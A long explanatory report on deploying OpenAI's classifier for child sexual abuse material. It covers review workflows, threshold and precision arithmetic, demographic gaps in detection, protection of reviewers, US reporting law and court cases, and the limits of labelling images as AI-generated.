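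The reviewer sees the platform's policies next to the item. By default, ROOST lets reviewers close the case without action, move it to another queue or send it to the NCMEC queue. The platform can add its own actions, such as a ban. Reviewers can also leave internal comments, for example to ask for a second opinion. Neither the reported user nor the person who complained can see them.

The NCMEC queue is organized by user, while the ordinary queues handle single items. When a reviewer sends a picture there, Coop checks whether the uploader already has an open case. If so, it adds the picture to that case. Otherwise, ROOST explains, Coop gathers all the media ever associated with the user across the platform into one new case, which leads to one report. For an offender with forty abuse images, NCMEC then receives one report where it might otherwise have received forty.

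Gathering all of a user's media can invade an innocent family's privacy. If the first reviewer misjudges a family photo, a second person may look through everything that family ever uploaded, including private pictures. A platform should therefore train its reviewers to treat a transfer to the NCMEC queue as a serious step.

Coop limits who can see this material. In the default roles listed in ROOST's *User Guide*, an ordinary moderator can use the review tool but cannot see NCMEC data, while a child safety moderator can access both. An analyst can write rules and view the queues but cannot access either. These limits protect users' privacy and spare staff from seeing abuse images unnecessarily.

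ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes several settings that administrators can now change without editing the database. They can require moderators to choose a policy reason before acting, decide how long a user's strikes count, and turn appeals on or off. For CSAM decisions, a platform should want both required reasons and appeals. A wrongly accused user may lose an account with years of photos in it, and the person handling the appeal needs to know the first reviewer's reason. It would also be sensible to have a different reviewer handle the appeal.

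Coop has space for a model card for each outside tool it connects to. If a supplier has published nothing, the fields stay empty. ROOST designed it this way to push suppliers to publish.

### High, middle and low scores

Because the classifier gives each image a score, a platform can handle high-scoring and low-scoring images differently. The aim is to act quickly on the most worrying images without letting software make decisions that are hard to undo.

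When an image scores high, the software can immediately hide it, stop the account from posting and put the case at the top of the review queue. If the reviewer finds that the photo is harmless, the platform can restore it within minutes and apologize. A permanent ban or a report to NCMEC is much harder to reverse, so a person should review the case first. Amazon's 380,000 reports from its training data show the risk of reporting without that review.

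Pictures with middling scores need the most judgement. The platform can keep them hidden for a few hours and show the reviewer more context, such as earlier complaints about the account. Reviewers may disagree about the age of the person pictured, so difficult cases should go to someone more experienced.

Pictures with low scores can go online without review. A platform might check a random sample of them to find out what the classifier misses, but then strangers would look at users' private photos, nearly all of them innocent. A better first step is to let other evidence override a low score. For example, if a user reports a picture as child abuse, a reviewer should look at it whatever its score.

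The number of reviewers limits how low the cut-off can be. Suppose a platform's reviewers can judge 200 pictures a day and its cut-off sends them 600. After a week, 2,800 pictures are waiting, and an urgent one may be anywhere among them. A low cut-off without enough reviewers can therefore leave a child waiting longer. The platform can hire more reviewers or raise the cut-off, though a higher cut-off will miss more abuse. It can also sort the queue by score so that the backlog consists of the less likely cases.

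Platforms also need to review their cut-offs over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. That warning covers the ordinary model, but the CSAM classifier's name also ends in "latest", so its users should expect changes too. A platform that stores each score with the reviewer's decision can notice when the same score starts to mean something different.

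Runway, which makes AI video and image generators, has a simpler procedure. It scans everything users provide with hash matching and a CSAM classifier, and it uses other classifiers to look for attempts to create CSAM. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, people review all flagged content, and the company reports whatever they confirm. It made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Reviewing every flag is probably realistic for a company with a few hundred reports a year, but a large social network would need a great many reviewers to do the same.

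### Protecting reviewers

People who review CSAM professionally may suffer lasting psychological harm, and a classifier can reduce their exposure by sorting the material first. AiSeek reports that in OpenAI's initial evaluation on ChatGPT uploads, the new classifier cut the number of images for human review by 48 percent while finding nearly the same number of abuse images. Reviewers therefore have much less work, but they still see about as many abuse images as before, with fewer harmless pictures in between. If a manager responded by giving each reviewer twice as many cases, each reviewer would see roughly twice as much abuse in a day.

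The platform therefore has to limit the exposure itself. Review tools commonly blur pictures, show them small or in black and white, and mute videos until the reviewer decides they need more detail. Often they don't, because a small grey image or the first seconds of a video may be enough to judge the material. Hash matching also spares reviewers further copies of an image that one of them has already confirmed as abuse.

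Staffing matters as much as software. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes continuous coaching for reviewers, regular checks on whether they apply the policies consistently, and specialized teams for severe harms such as child sexual abuse. A specialized team gets better training and spares other reviewers from seeing this material, but it means that a few people see most of the worst of it. They need limits on their daily hours, access to counselling and the right to move to other work without harming their careers.

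OpenAI points developers to recommendations from WeProtect, an international alliance against online child abuse, and advises them to use review tools that limit reviewers' unnecessary exposure to the images. It leaves a full well-being programme until later. Any platform that turns on a classifier should have at least a basic version, because the classifier will start flagging images for people to review on its first day.

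### Thorn's and Google's classifiers

OpenAI's classifier joins two older products, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API. The three differ most in the file types they cover and what their makers have published.

| | OpenAI's classifier | Thorn's Safer | Google's Content Safety API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Application and approval | Contact with Thorn | Application and approval |
| Cost | Free | Commercial product | Free |
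| Media | Images | Images, videos and some text | Images and videos |
| Result | Scores for suspected CSAM and AI-generated CSAM | Detection of possible CSAM, with context labels | Priority for review |
| Published evidence | Model card with test results | Case studies and an impact report, but no model card | No model card |

Cost matters most to small companies. ROOST says classifiers for novel CSAM have often been prohibitively expensive, although it does not name a supplier. A paid service may still be worth the money for a company that needs help with more than images. Safer can also check text for signs of exploitation, and Thorn offers consulting to AI companies. One customer describes three months of red teaming, in which Thorn's specialists looked for ways to misuse the customer's models and found gaps in its child-safety policies.

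For video, the choice is between Google and Thorn. A platform could send still frames from a video to OpenAI's classifier, but OpenAI has not tested the model on video, so it is unknown how well this works. The platform would also have to choose which frames to send, and it might leave out the only ones that show abuse.

Google's product has an advantage for platforms that don't want to send users' pictures to another company. OpenAI's classifier needs the picture itself, but the embeddings version of Google's product, described in the last section, works without it.

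OpenAI has published much more evidence than other developers of such classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the others do not publish model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products are better or worse. Safer has a case study on VSCO, a photo-sharing company that used it to scan all uploads from 2020 to 2025. The case study is good evidence that Safer can handle a large platform's traffic, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy, because a customer cannot count the abuse images that the software missed.

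The lack of a model card does not make Thorn's or Google's classifier worse. Both have been in use for years, and their makers may have good test results they have not published. A buyer should ask for these results, including those for the youngest children and for AI-generated images, and should be more cautious about a supplier that refuses.

A platform approved to use both Google's classifier and OpenAI's could also compare them itself, since Coop connects to both. It could run them on the same uploads for a month and count how many confirmed abuse images each one found and how many innocent pictures each one sent to reviewers. The platform still wouldn't know how many abuse images both classifiers missed, but it would learn which one finds more on its own traffic for the same amount of review work, and whether the second one finds enough extra images to justify keeping both.

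## What the classifier's test results show

Until a platform has access to classifiers and can compare them on its own traffic, it has to rely on published tests. OpenAI divides its tests into an offline evaluation, on images that already had labels, and an online evaluation, on images that users had uploaded. The offline evaluation is a better measure of how much abuse the classifier misses, and the online one of how much work it creates for reviewers.

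### Results on labelled images

OpenAI tested the classifier offline on labeled images that it had kept out of the training data, so it could count the abuse images that the classifier missed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main CSAM signal detected only about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5 and 90.3 percent in every other reported racial group.

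These are recall figures, and recall depends on the threshold. A classifier that flagged every picture would have a recall of 100 percent and be useless. A platform therefore needs to know how much precision it would lose by raising recall, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the model card gives substantial detail on this.

The card covers both photographic and AI-generated material, according to ROOST. The classifier can make two mistakes with an AI-generated image. The main signal may miss the abuse, so nobody reviews the picture. Or the main signal may catch it while the second signal fails to mark it as AI-generated, so a reviewer sees the picture without any hint about its origin. The first mistake is much worse, so a platform should check the main signal's recall on AI-generated images before it checks how well the second signal works. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent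 Necessity for Child Safety* lists the miss rate on AI-generated CSAM among the facts a safety engineer typically can't find out about a tool.

The held-out images, like the training images, came from past cases, so recall could be considerably lower on kinds of abuse image that are rare in those cases.

### Results on user uploads

Based on the online evaluation, OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48 percent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's statement that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, since roughly the same number of abuse images were found among about half as many flagged images.

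Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse. The new classifier flags 520 images and finds the same 200. The share of flags that are correct rises from 20 percent to 38 percent, which is 1.92 times as high (1 divided by 0.52). This ratio is the same for any number of abuse images, as long as both tools find the same number. If "roughly" meant that the new classifier found 190 abuse images instead of 200, the ratio would be 1.83.

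A platform can't work out from the ratio alone how many of its flags will be correct. Precision could have risen from 2 percent to 4 percent, or from 50 percent to 96 percent. The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52 percent, because the new classifier's would then exceed 100 percent. So nearly half of the old tool's flags, or more, must have been wrong.

The number of innocent users' pictures sent to reviewers falls by more than 48 percent. In the example, the old tool sent reviewers 800 harmless pictures and the new classifier sends 320, a fall of 60 percent. If the old tool's precision was higher than 20 percent, the fall was even larger.

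The comparison can't show how many abuse images both tools missed. If each found 200, the uploads might have contained 220 or 1,000. Equal totals also don't mean that the tools found the same images. Each could have found 30 that the other missed, and if the 30 that the new classifier missed mostly showed one group of children, the totals wouldn't show it.

The overlap between the tools would give a rough estimate of the total number of abuse images. If each tool found 200 and they had 180 in common, the new classifier found 90 percent of what the old one found. If it also found 90 percent of the rest, the total would be about 222. This is probably too low, since an image that is hard for one classifier is often hard for another.

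Newsroom America also doesn't name the existing tool that OpenAI compared the classifier with. It may be Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was running on uploads in September 2025, but OpenAI could have changed its system since then. Even if it was Thorn's, the result would apply only to one version of it, at the threshold OpenAI had chosen. I wouldn't use the 48 percent to rank the two products.

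The uploads came from ChatGPT, and AiSeek cautions that the results may not apply to other services. People give ChatGPT a lot of screenshots, documents and photos of things they want explained. A service that stores family albums has far more pictures of children in swimsuits or in the bath, which may be harder for a classifier to distinguish from abuse.

### Why precision falls in real traffic

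ROOST notes that the model card explains why precision on a held-out set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The main reason is a difference in base rates. A test set may contain thousands of abuse images, but such images are extremely rare on most platforms.

In this invented example, users upload 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are CSAM. The classifier has a recall of 85 percent, so it finds 85 of the 100 abuse images. Its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, so it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent images. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,085 images, of which 85 are CSAM, so precision is about 8 percent.

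Now suppose the same classifier runs on a test set of 1,000,000 images, half of them CSAM. It finds 425,000 abuse images and wrongly flags 500 innocent ones, for a precision of 99.9 percent. Precision is higher only because this test set has fewer innocent images and far more abuse images.

The general formula, with every rate written as a fraction, is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

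The calculation is easier with odds. Dividing the recall by the false-positive rate gives 0.85 / 0.001 = 850, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is CSAM by 850. If abuse images and innocent ones are equally common, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 850 to 1. If there is one abuse image for every 9,999 innocent ones, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to 850 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 12. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the starting probability is much lower in the second.

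| Share of CSAM among the images | Precision of the invented classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

How far to trust a flag depends on which uploads are being checked. Among all uploads to a platform, CSAM may be as rare as in the last two rows. Among uploads from accounts that have already had a hash match, it may be closer to 1 in 100, and at that rate most flags are correct. A reviewer should therefore consider what else is known about the account.

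Hash matching also lowers the classifier's precision, even though it improves the platform's protection. Suppose 80 of the 100 abuse images are already on a hash list and the platform removes them first, as OpenAI's instructions require. The classifier then finds 17 of the remaining 20 but still flags about 1,000 innocent images, so its precision drops below 2 percent. Together, the two checks have found 97 of the 100 images. A manager who saw only the classifier's precision might switch it off, even though the 17 images it found are the most likely to show an unidentified child.

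A low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. If a test includes 10,000 innocent images and the true rate is 0.1 percent, the classifier should wrongly flag about 10, but by chance it might flag five or 18. A platform with a million uploads that relied on such a test would then expect either 500 or 1,800 false flags, which would require very different numbers of reviewers. The result also depends on which innocent images are used. Including many landscapes makes the classifier look better than it would be on ordinary uploads, while using difficult pictures, such as adults who look young, makes it look worse.

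### What happens when the threshold moves

A platform that gets too many false flags can raise its threshold. The next table continues the invented example of 1,000,000 images, 100 of which are CSAM. The rates at each threshold are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Abuse images found | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
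| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold catches more abuse images, but it also flags more innocent images for each extra abuse image caught. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 25 more abuse images and flags 900 more innocent ones, or 36 for each extra abuse image. Moving from medium to low catches ten more and flags 9,000 more innocent ones, or 900 for each. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per image, checking all the flagged images takes 80 minutes at the high threshold, nine hours at the medium one and 84 hours at the low one.

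Whether 900 innocent pictures are too many for one abuse image is a moral judgement as well as a budget decision. The abuse image may lead the police to a child in danger, but most of the 900 pictures belong to people who did nothing wrong, and some show those people's children.

Sorting the queue by score makes the choice easier. At the medium threshold, reviewers receive 1,085 pictures, 85 of which are abuse images. The 160 pictures with the highest scores include 60 of those 85, so reviewers who start with them find 71 percent of the abuse images after checking 15 percent of the queue.

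The same example also shows why recall is hard to measure on real uploads. At the medium threshold, the classifier misses 15 abuse images among the almost 999,000 pictures it doesn't flag. A reviewer checking those pictures at random would find about one abuse image in every 67,000. To get a usable estimate, a company would need people to look at hundreds of thousands of private photos. Few users would accept that, so recall figures mostly come from labelled test sets.

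### What three early partners found

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each, at 72, 25 and 90 percent. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which company the classifier worked best for.

Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video generation models for developers, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. That is good precision. The invented classifier above, at its medium threshold, would reach that only if about one in 330 images were CSAM. The high-confidence flags most likely come from a much stricter threshold, although fal's traffic may also contain more abuse material than most.

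Some of the remaining 28 percent of fal's flags could have been CSAM that was already known, since fal counted only novel material, and others could have been exploitative images that fall short of the legal definition. The 72 percent figure leaves out all flags with lower confidence, where precision is almost certainly worse, and it doesn't measure how many abuse images got no flag. Its reliability also depends on how many flags fal reviewed. If fal's reviewers confirmed 18 of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 52 and 86 percent, but if they confirmed 1,800 of 2,500, the range would narrow to between 70 and 74 percent.

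At invideo AI, which makes software for generating videos, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This rate is related to precision but could be higher or lower, because it measures what the company did after a flag. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged cases contain CSAM, and those 40 come from only 25 users. If each ban counts once, the company bans 25 users and reports one ban for every four cases, although precision is 40 percent. Or suppose ten cases contain CSAM and another 15 contain sexual content that is legal but breaks the company's rules. The company again bans 25 users, but precision for CSAM is only 10 percent. The result does show that flags led to action fairly often, and a company planning its review team could use it as a rough guide to how many cases will need a decision about an account.

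SafetyKit, which sells AI software for content moderation, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This figure is closest to recall, the share of actual cases that a classifier detects. Drawings are a demanding test because they may have little in common with photographs in colour, texture or proportions, so the result is encouraging for platforms where people share animation. But the classifier could also be wrongly flagging many harmless drawings. A classifier that flagged every cartoon of a child would score 100 percent on SafetyKit's test but be unusable on a site for comics. The result also doesn't show how much realistic AI-generated material the classifier would detect, since those images look much more like photographs.

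The results also depend on how SafetyKit collected its cases. If it found them through an older tool or user complaints, they may be easier to detect than drawings that nobody noticed.

OpenAI made all three results public, and it has an interest in good ones. The results are still useful because each comes from a company that used the classifier on the kind of material it handles, and fal's reviewers looked at the flagged pictures.

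### Which children the classifier misses

The racial gap in detection is the most serious weakness in the results. The main signal missed about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black in OpenAI's test set, compared with 97 to 155 per 1,000 in the other reported groups. Images tagged as Black were 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set is representative of real cases, the systems meant to protect children could be more likely to miss abuse of Black children.

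Reviewers don't see an image the classifier misses unless another check flags it or a user reports it. Better training for reviewers therefore does little to catch these images.

An overall recall figure could hide this gap. If one in ten abuse images in a test set were tagged as Black, and the classifier found 61.3 percent of those and 88 percent of the rest, overall recall would be 85 percent, which looks unremarkable. OpenAI made the gap visible by reporting the groups separately. Rodriguez and colleagues think other classifiers probably have similar gaps, because researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. A platform that rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3 percent figure might switch to one with an equal or larger gap that its maker has never published.

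Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Even if the test had included only 31 images tagged as Black, with 19 of them detected, the plausible range for the true recall would be about 44 to 76 percent, below the next group's 84.5 percent. This assumes the images are independent of each other. If many came from a few cases, one difficult series could lower the whole group's result.

There are several other possible causes, and the 61.3 percent figure doesn't show which is right:

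- The training data may have contained too few abuse images of Black children, perhaps because people and older tools had reported fewer of them.
- Dark skin may lose detail in badly lit or heavily compressed pictures, which would leave the model with less to work with.
- The model may judge some Black children to be older than they are and treat the images as adult pornography.

The remedy depends on the cause. More training images would help with the first cause, and perhaps with the second if enough of them were of poor quality. For the third, developers would need to check the model's errors by apparent age within each racial group. OpenAI can't easily fix the first problem alone because it depends on outside organizations for data. Rodriguez and colleagues still expect the company to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

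A platform could lower its threshold in the meantime, but this would cause more false flags for everyone. Lowering it only for Black children would require software that guesses the race of each child in users' photos, and would expose more innocent Black families to review. For a fair comparison, a platform would also want to know how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary photos from each group, because it can miss more abuse of one group's children and also wrongly flag more of their parents' photos.

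The size of the gap is less certain because the racial tags do not measure physical appearance. A dark-skinned child from southern India would probably be in a different category from a Black American child, even though poor lighting might affect both pictures in the same way. If skin tone is the cause, some children in the groups with better results are also at higher risk, and the averages for those groups hide this. Most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States, where the categories fit even less well. Results by measured skin tone and image quality would be more useful for fixing the model.

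Results are also weaker for the youngest children, according to ROOST. One possible reason is that innocent nudity, such as in bath photos, is much more common in pictures of babies and toddlers, so nudity is weaker evidence of abuse and the classifier has to rely on subtler signs. Close-up pictures may also show too little of a small child for the model to estimate an age. The weakness is worrying because children this young can't report the abuse themselves, and detection may be the only way anyone outside the home learns of it.

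OpenAI also reports results by sex. Separate figures matter because boys may appear in very few of the images. If 98 percent of the images show girls, as in the IWF's recent AI-generated images, a classifier could miss half of the images of boys and its overall recall would be less than one percentage point lower than if it performed equally well for both sexes.

### Video

The classifier wasn't tested on video, which is a large gap because companies sent NCMEC almost as many videos as images in 2025. A platform that checks still frames from videos can't assume that the results for images apply. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent images and a platform checks 100 frames from each video. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 frames of an innocent video pass would be 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent, so about 9.5 percent of innocent videos would have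 at least one flagged frame. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. But it could still be many times the rate for single images.

Recall could rise or fall. More frames give the classifier more chances to find abuse, but a video may have motion blur and poor light throughout. Before turning on frame checks, a platform can at least run them on a few thousand videos it knows to be innocent and count the flags to estimate how many reviewers it needs. To learn how much abuse the checks would miss, it would need an organization that may lawfully hold real abuse videos to run the test.

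## Reporting a confirmed image and the use of the AI-generated label

US law requires a company that confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse to report it, but lets the company decide nearly everything the report contains.

### What the law requires

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online company to report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent CSAM offence. The section does not define actual knowledge. A reviewer who looks at a picture and judges it to be CSAM surely has it. A classifier's score is only an estimate and probably does not count as actual knowledge, although a company that left thousands of high-scoring pictures unreviewed would be taking a legal risk.

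The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended companies' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading a minor to take part in illegal sexual activity). It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and willfully fail to report.

| | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
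|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

Section 2258A sets no fine for a useless report, so a company that is unsure about a picture has a financial reason to report it anyway.

After it files a report, the company must preserve the report's contents for one year. Before the REPORT Act the period was 90 days, so the evidence could be gone by the time an overworked police force asked for it. The company must also preserve other files that are reasonably accessible and may give context. It must store everything securely and limit which employees can see it. It may keep the material longer to help fight child exploitation.

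Section 2258A expressly leaves companies free not to monitor users or scan files for abuse, and a company that never looks rarely gains the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. This gap has a constitutional reason. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the state, and defendants could then challenge the evidence as the product of a warrantless search.

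Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further. Under the Act, Ofcom can expect certain services to look for known CSAM. It also provides for companies to report what they detect to the National Crime Agency, except material they already report abroad, for example to NCMEC.

The European Union has no close equivalent of the CyberTipline. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it rules out any general duty to monitor users. EU privacy rules give private messages stronger protection, though a temporary exemption let messaging services scan them for CSAM voluntarily. The exemption was due to expire in April 2026, and Thorn's warning this year of a new legal gap suggests that nothing had replaced it in time. A company may therefore be free to run a classifier on messages in the United States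 but need legal advice before doing so in the EU.

### A useful report and a useless one

US law requires a report to give the company's contact details and the facts of the apparent offence. The company has "sole discretion" over whether to include more specific details, including the suspect's identity, the location and the image itself. A report can therefore be legal without being useful to the police.

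Suppose a man uses the photo-editing app of the three-person company described earlier. Over six evenings he uploads pictures of one child and asks the app to alter them, but it refuses. The classifier flags three of the uploads, and a reviewer opens all three and confirms that they are CSAM. In one of his instructions, the man mentions that the child will be staying with him at the weekend. The table compares two ways of reporting him, based mainly on the fields OpenAI recommends in its Child Safety Blueprint.

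| Field | Useless report | Useful report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A username | Username, email address, phone number, device ID |
| What | "Suspected CSAM", no file | The three files, their hashes and the man's instructions |
| Where | Blank | IP address and port number for each upload |
| When | The date of the report | Time and time zone of each upload, and when the company found it |
| Viewed by a person | Blank | Yes, all three files |
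| AI origin | "Generative AI" box ticked | Suspected, based on a classifier score; the child may be real |
| Urgency | Blank | High, with the sentence about the weekend |
| Grouping | Three separate reports | One report on the user |

NCMEC may not know which country's police should receive the useless report. If it guesses correctly, an officer still has to demand the missing information from the company through legal process, and the answer may not arrive until after the weekend.

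The port number matters because mobile networks often put many customers behind a single IP address, and the network operator may need the port and the exact time to tell them apart. The time zone also matters, because home IP addresses can pass from one customer to another, and a mistake of a few hours might send the police to the wrong house.

Reporting a conversation takes more judgement. OpenAI advises companies to include enough of the chat to make its meaning clear and to leave out unnecessary personal data. A single message such as "are you home alone?" is hard to interpret without the messages around it, but a year of a teenager's private chats would expose far more than an investigator needs.

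It is unclear from OpenAI's totals how often it follows its own advice to group one user's files. In the first half of 2024 it made 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, or 3.4 pieces per report, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. In the first halves of both 2025 and 2026 it made slightly more reports than there were pieces of content. OpenAI may still have followed the advice, since many users may have made a single prohibited request before it banned them, and supplementary reports add to the count without adding content. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of users it reported.

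### Why a person should look at the image

A reviewer can catch the classifier's mistakes before they reach the police. In the United States, the review also affects whether the police may open the file.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police usually need a warrant to open someone's private files. Under the private search doctrine, however, if a company has already opened a file by its own choice, police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did.

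In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to the hashes of known CSAM. Google reported the attachments without anyone at the company opening them, and a police officer later opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that the officer had gone further than Google because the officer learned what the pictures showed, while Google had only reported a match.

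The Second Circuit, which includes New York, reached the same conclusion about an unopened file in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith while the law was unsettled. Officers in New York can hardly rely on that good-faith exception now that the court has ruled.

Other courts disagree. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit let police open files that nobody at Google had viewed, because a hash match made it practically certain what the files contained.

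These three cases all concerned known images, so a person had already looked at a matching picture. When a classifier flags a novel image, it may be that no one has viewed any copy before. An officer who opened it would then be the first person to check what it shows, and the reasoning in *Wilson* and *Maher* applies even more strongly. Police can't rely much on *Miller* either, because a classifier's flag is far less certain than a hash match. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of OpenAI's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM, and precision can be much lower when abuse images are rare. It is therefore safest to assume that police anywhere in the United States need a warrant to open a novel image that a classifier has flagged but no person has reviewed.

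Getting the warrant may be difficult. The officer has to show a judge probable cause, which means roughly a fair probability that the file contains evidence of a crime. A flag that is right 72 percent of the time might be enough, but one that is right 8 percent of the time probably isn't. The company may never have measured how often flags on its own service are right. The officer could look for other evidence, such as the user's messages or an earlier hash match, but this takes time.

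The company can avoid most of this delay by having a trained reviewer open the picture. It has to record exactly which files the reviewer opened. If the reviewer looks at three of a user's forty pictures and the company reports all forty, the police can safely open only those three without a warrant. The CyberTipline form has a field for whether the company viewed a file. If an employee leaves it blank, the police may have to get a warrant for a picture that someone at the company already examined.

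NCMEC faces a similar restriction. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC, a private nonprofit, as part of the government for Fourth Amendment purposes. Its analysts therefore can't be expected to open everything that a company chose not to open.

### Too many reports to investigate

In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with people at companies, NCMEC and police forces. They found that officers were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports could look almost the same, each with one uploaded image and one suspect, when only one suspect was abusing a child. Companies made the problem worse by leaving information out of their reports, and NCMEC had struggled to improve its technology quickly enough.

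NCMEC still received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day. It identified around one in 400 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Staff have to find these among the rest, and a report with blank fields gives them little information to work with.

According to ThreatCluster, the Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight large technology companies, including Meta and Roblox, over the quality of their reports. The eight submitted about 17 million reports, many without details that investigators need. If that total is for 2025, these companies made roughly 80 percent of all reports, and improving their forms could help police more than signing up hundreds of small services.

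NCMEC can't discard bad reports, because Section 2258A requires it to make each one available to at least one law enforcement agency after finishing its review. Congress extended this requirement in December 2025 to all the supplemental data in a report, according to the amendment history of the U.S. Code. Amazon alone submitted 1.1 million reports that year that contained no actionable information. Spending one minute on each would have taken an analyst more than 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. NCMEC presumably handled most of them in bulk, but someone first had to determine that this was safe.

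The REPORT Act's wider duty has added to the volume of reports, but ROOST warns that thousands of registered companies still report too little or nothing. It attributes this largely to a lack of tools and argues that stricter rules without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply.

Free classifiers should bring in more reports from these smaller companies. How much the reports help investigators depends mostly on what the company does after a classifier flags an image. Automatic reports without files would only lengthen the queue, but a hundred reports on novel images that a reviewer has opened, with complete account details, may lead investigators to several children nobody knew about.

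### What the AI-generated label can do

OpenAI's classifier gives a separate score for suspected AI-generated CSAM, which a company can use to label its report. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), flagging or filtering AI-generated images could help overloaded investigators put cases with real victims first.

The argument is sound for wholly invented scenes. Specialists who try to identify an unknown child compare details of the room, the clothes and other pictures in the series. If they learn early that the picture may be synthetic, they can check that first. The label can also point them to a different kind of inquiry. If a fake shows a real pupil's face, the police may be able to find the victim by asking at a school, while comparing the background with old case files would probably not help.

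But even a correct label can delay help for a real child. In the invented case above, the man might have uploaded photos that he had already altered with another program. Their high AI score could be correct, and the child would still be in his home at the weekend.

Wrong labels cause another problem, which gets worse when AI-generated images are rare. Suppose the police receive 1,000 confirmed abuse images, some wholly synthetic and the rest ordinary photographs of real children. Assume for illustration that the label correctly marks 90 percent of the synthetic images and wrongly marks 5 percent of the photographs.

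| Synthetic images among the 1,000 | Synthetic images labelled | Photographs wrongly labelled | Share of labelled images that show real children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

In the last row, almost three quarters of the images labelled as AI-generated are photographs of real children. That row may be closest to the general flow of reports. NCMEC's staff marked about 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, while companies and the public sent it 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. Its staff don't examine every file, so the true share of AI-generated files could be a good deal higher. Abuse images that an image generator produces are AI-generated by definition, so the company running it hardly needs a classifier to label them.

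The results OpenAI publicized at launch don't establish how accurate the label is, because the 48 percent reduction in flags, the three partners' results and the recall figures by race all concern the detection of abuse. ROOST reports that the OpenAI model card covers the classifier's performance on AI-generated material, but detecting abuse in a synthetic picture is a different task from recognizing that the picture is synthetic. Before using the label to order a queue, an organization would need to know how often photographs of real children wrongly receive it, with separate results for altered photos and for pictures from recent image generators. I have found no published figure for any of these.

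Companies often have better evidence of a picture's origin than a classifier's score. If a company's own model generated the picture, its records can prove it. Some companies also attach provenance data to what their models produce. Runway uses the C2PA standard to let people trace pictures back to its tools, but cautions that provenance is not a complete solution. According to OpenAI, NCMEC offers a separate hash list of AI-generated CSAM, so a match means people have already assessed the picture. The classifier is most useful for an unfamiliar upload with none of this evidence.

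The present form records the distinction poorly. Pfefferkorn and colleagues learned from interviews with companies and NCMEC that companies use the form's "Generative AI" checkbox to mean different things. One company might tick it because a user asked a chatbot for abuse material, and another because it found an old photograph in its training data.

OpenAI's Blueprint proposes three categories: confirmed or high-confidence AI, suspected AI, and unknown. It sensibly leaves out a "not AI" category, so a low score wouldn't count as proof that a picture is a photograph. None of the categories shows whether a real child appears in the picture. A form could ask about this separately and have the company state its evidence, such as generation records, a hash match, a reviewer's opinion or a classifier score. The officer reading the report could then judge how much weight to give the label.

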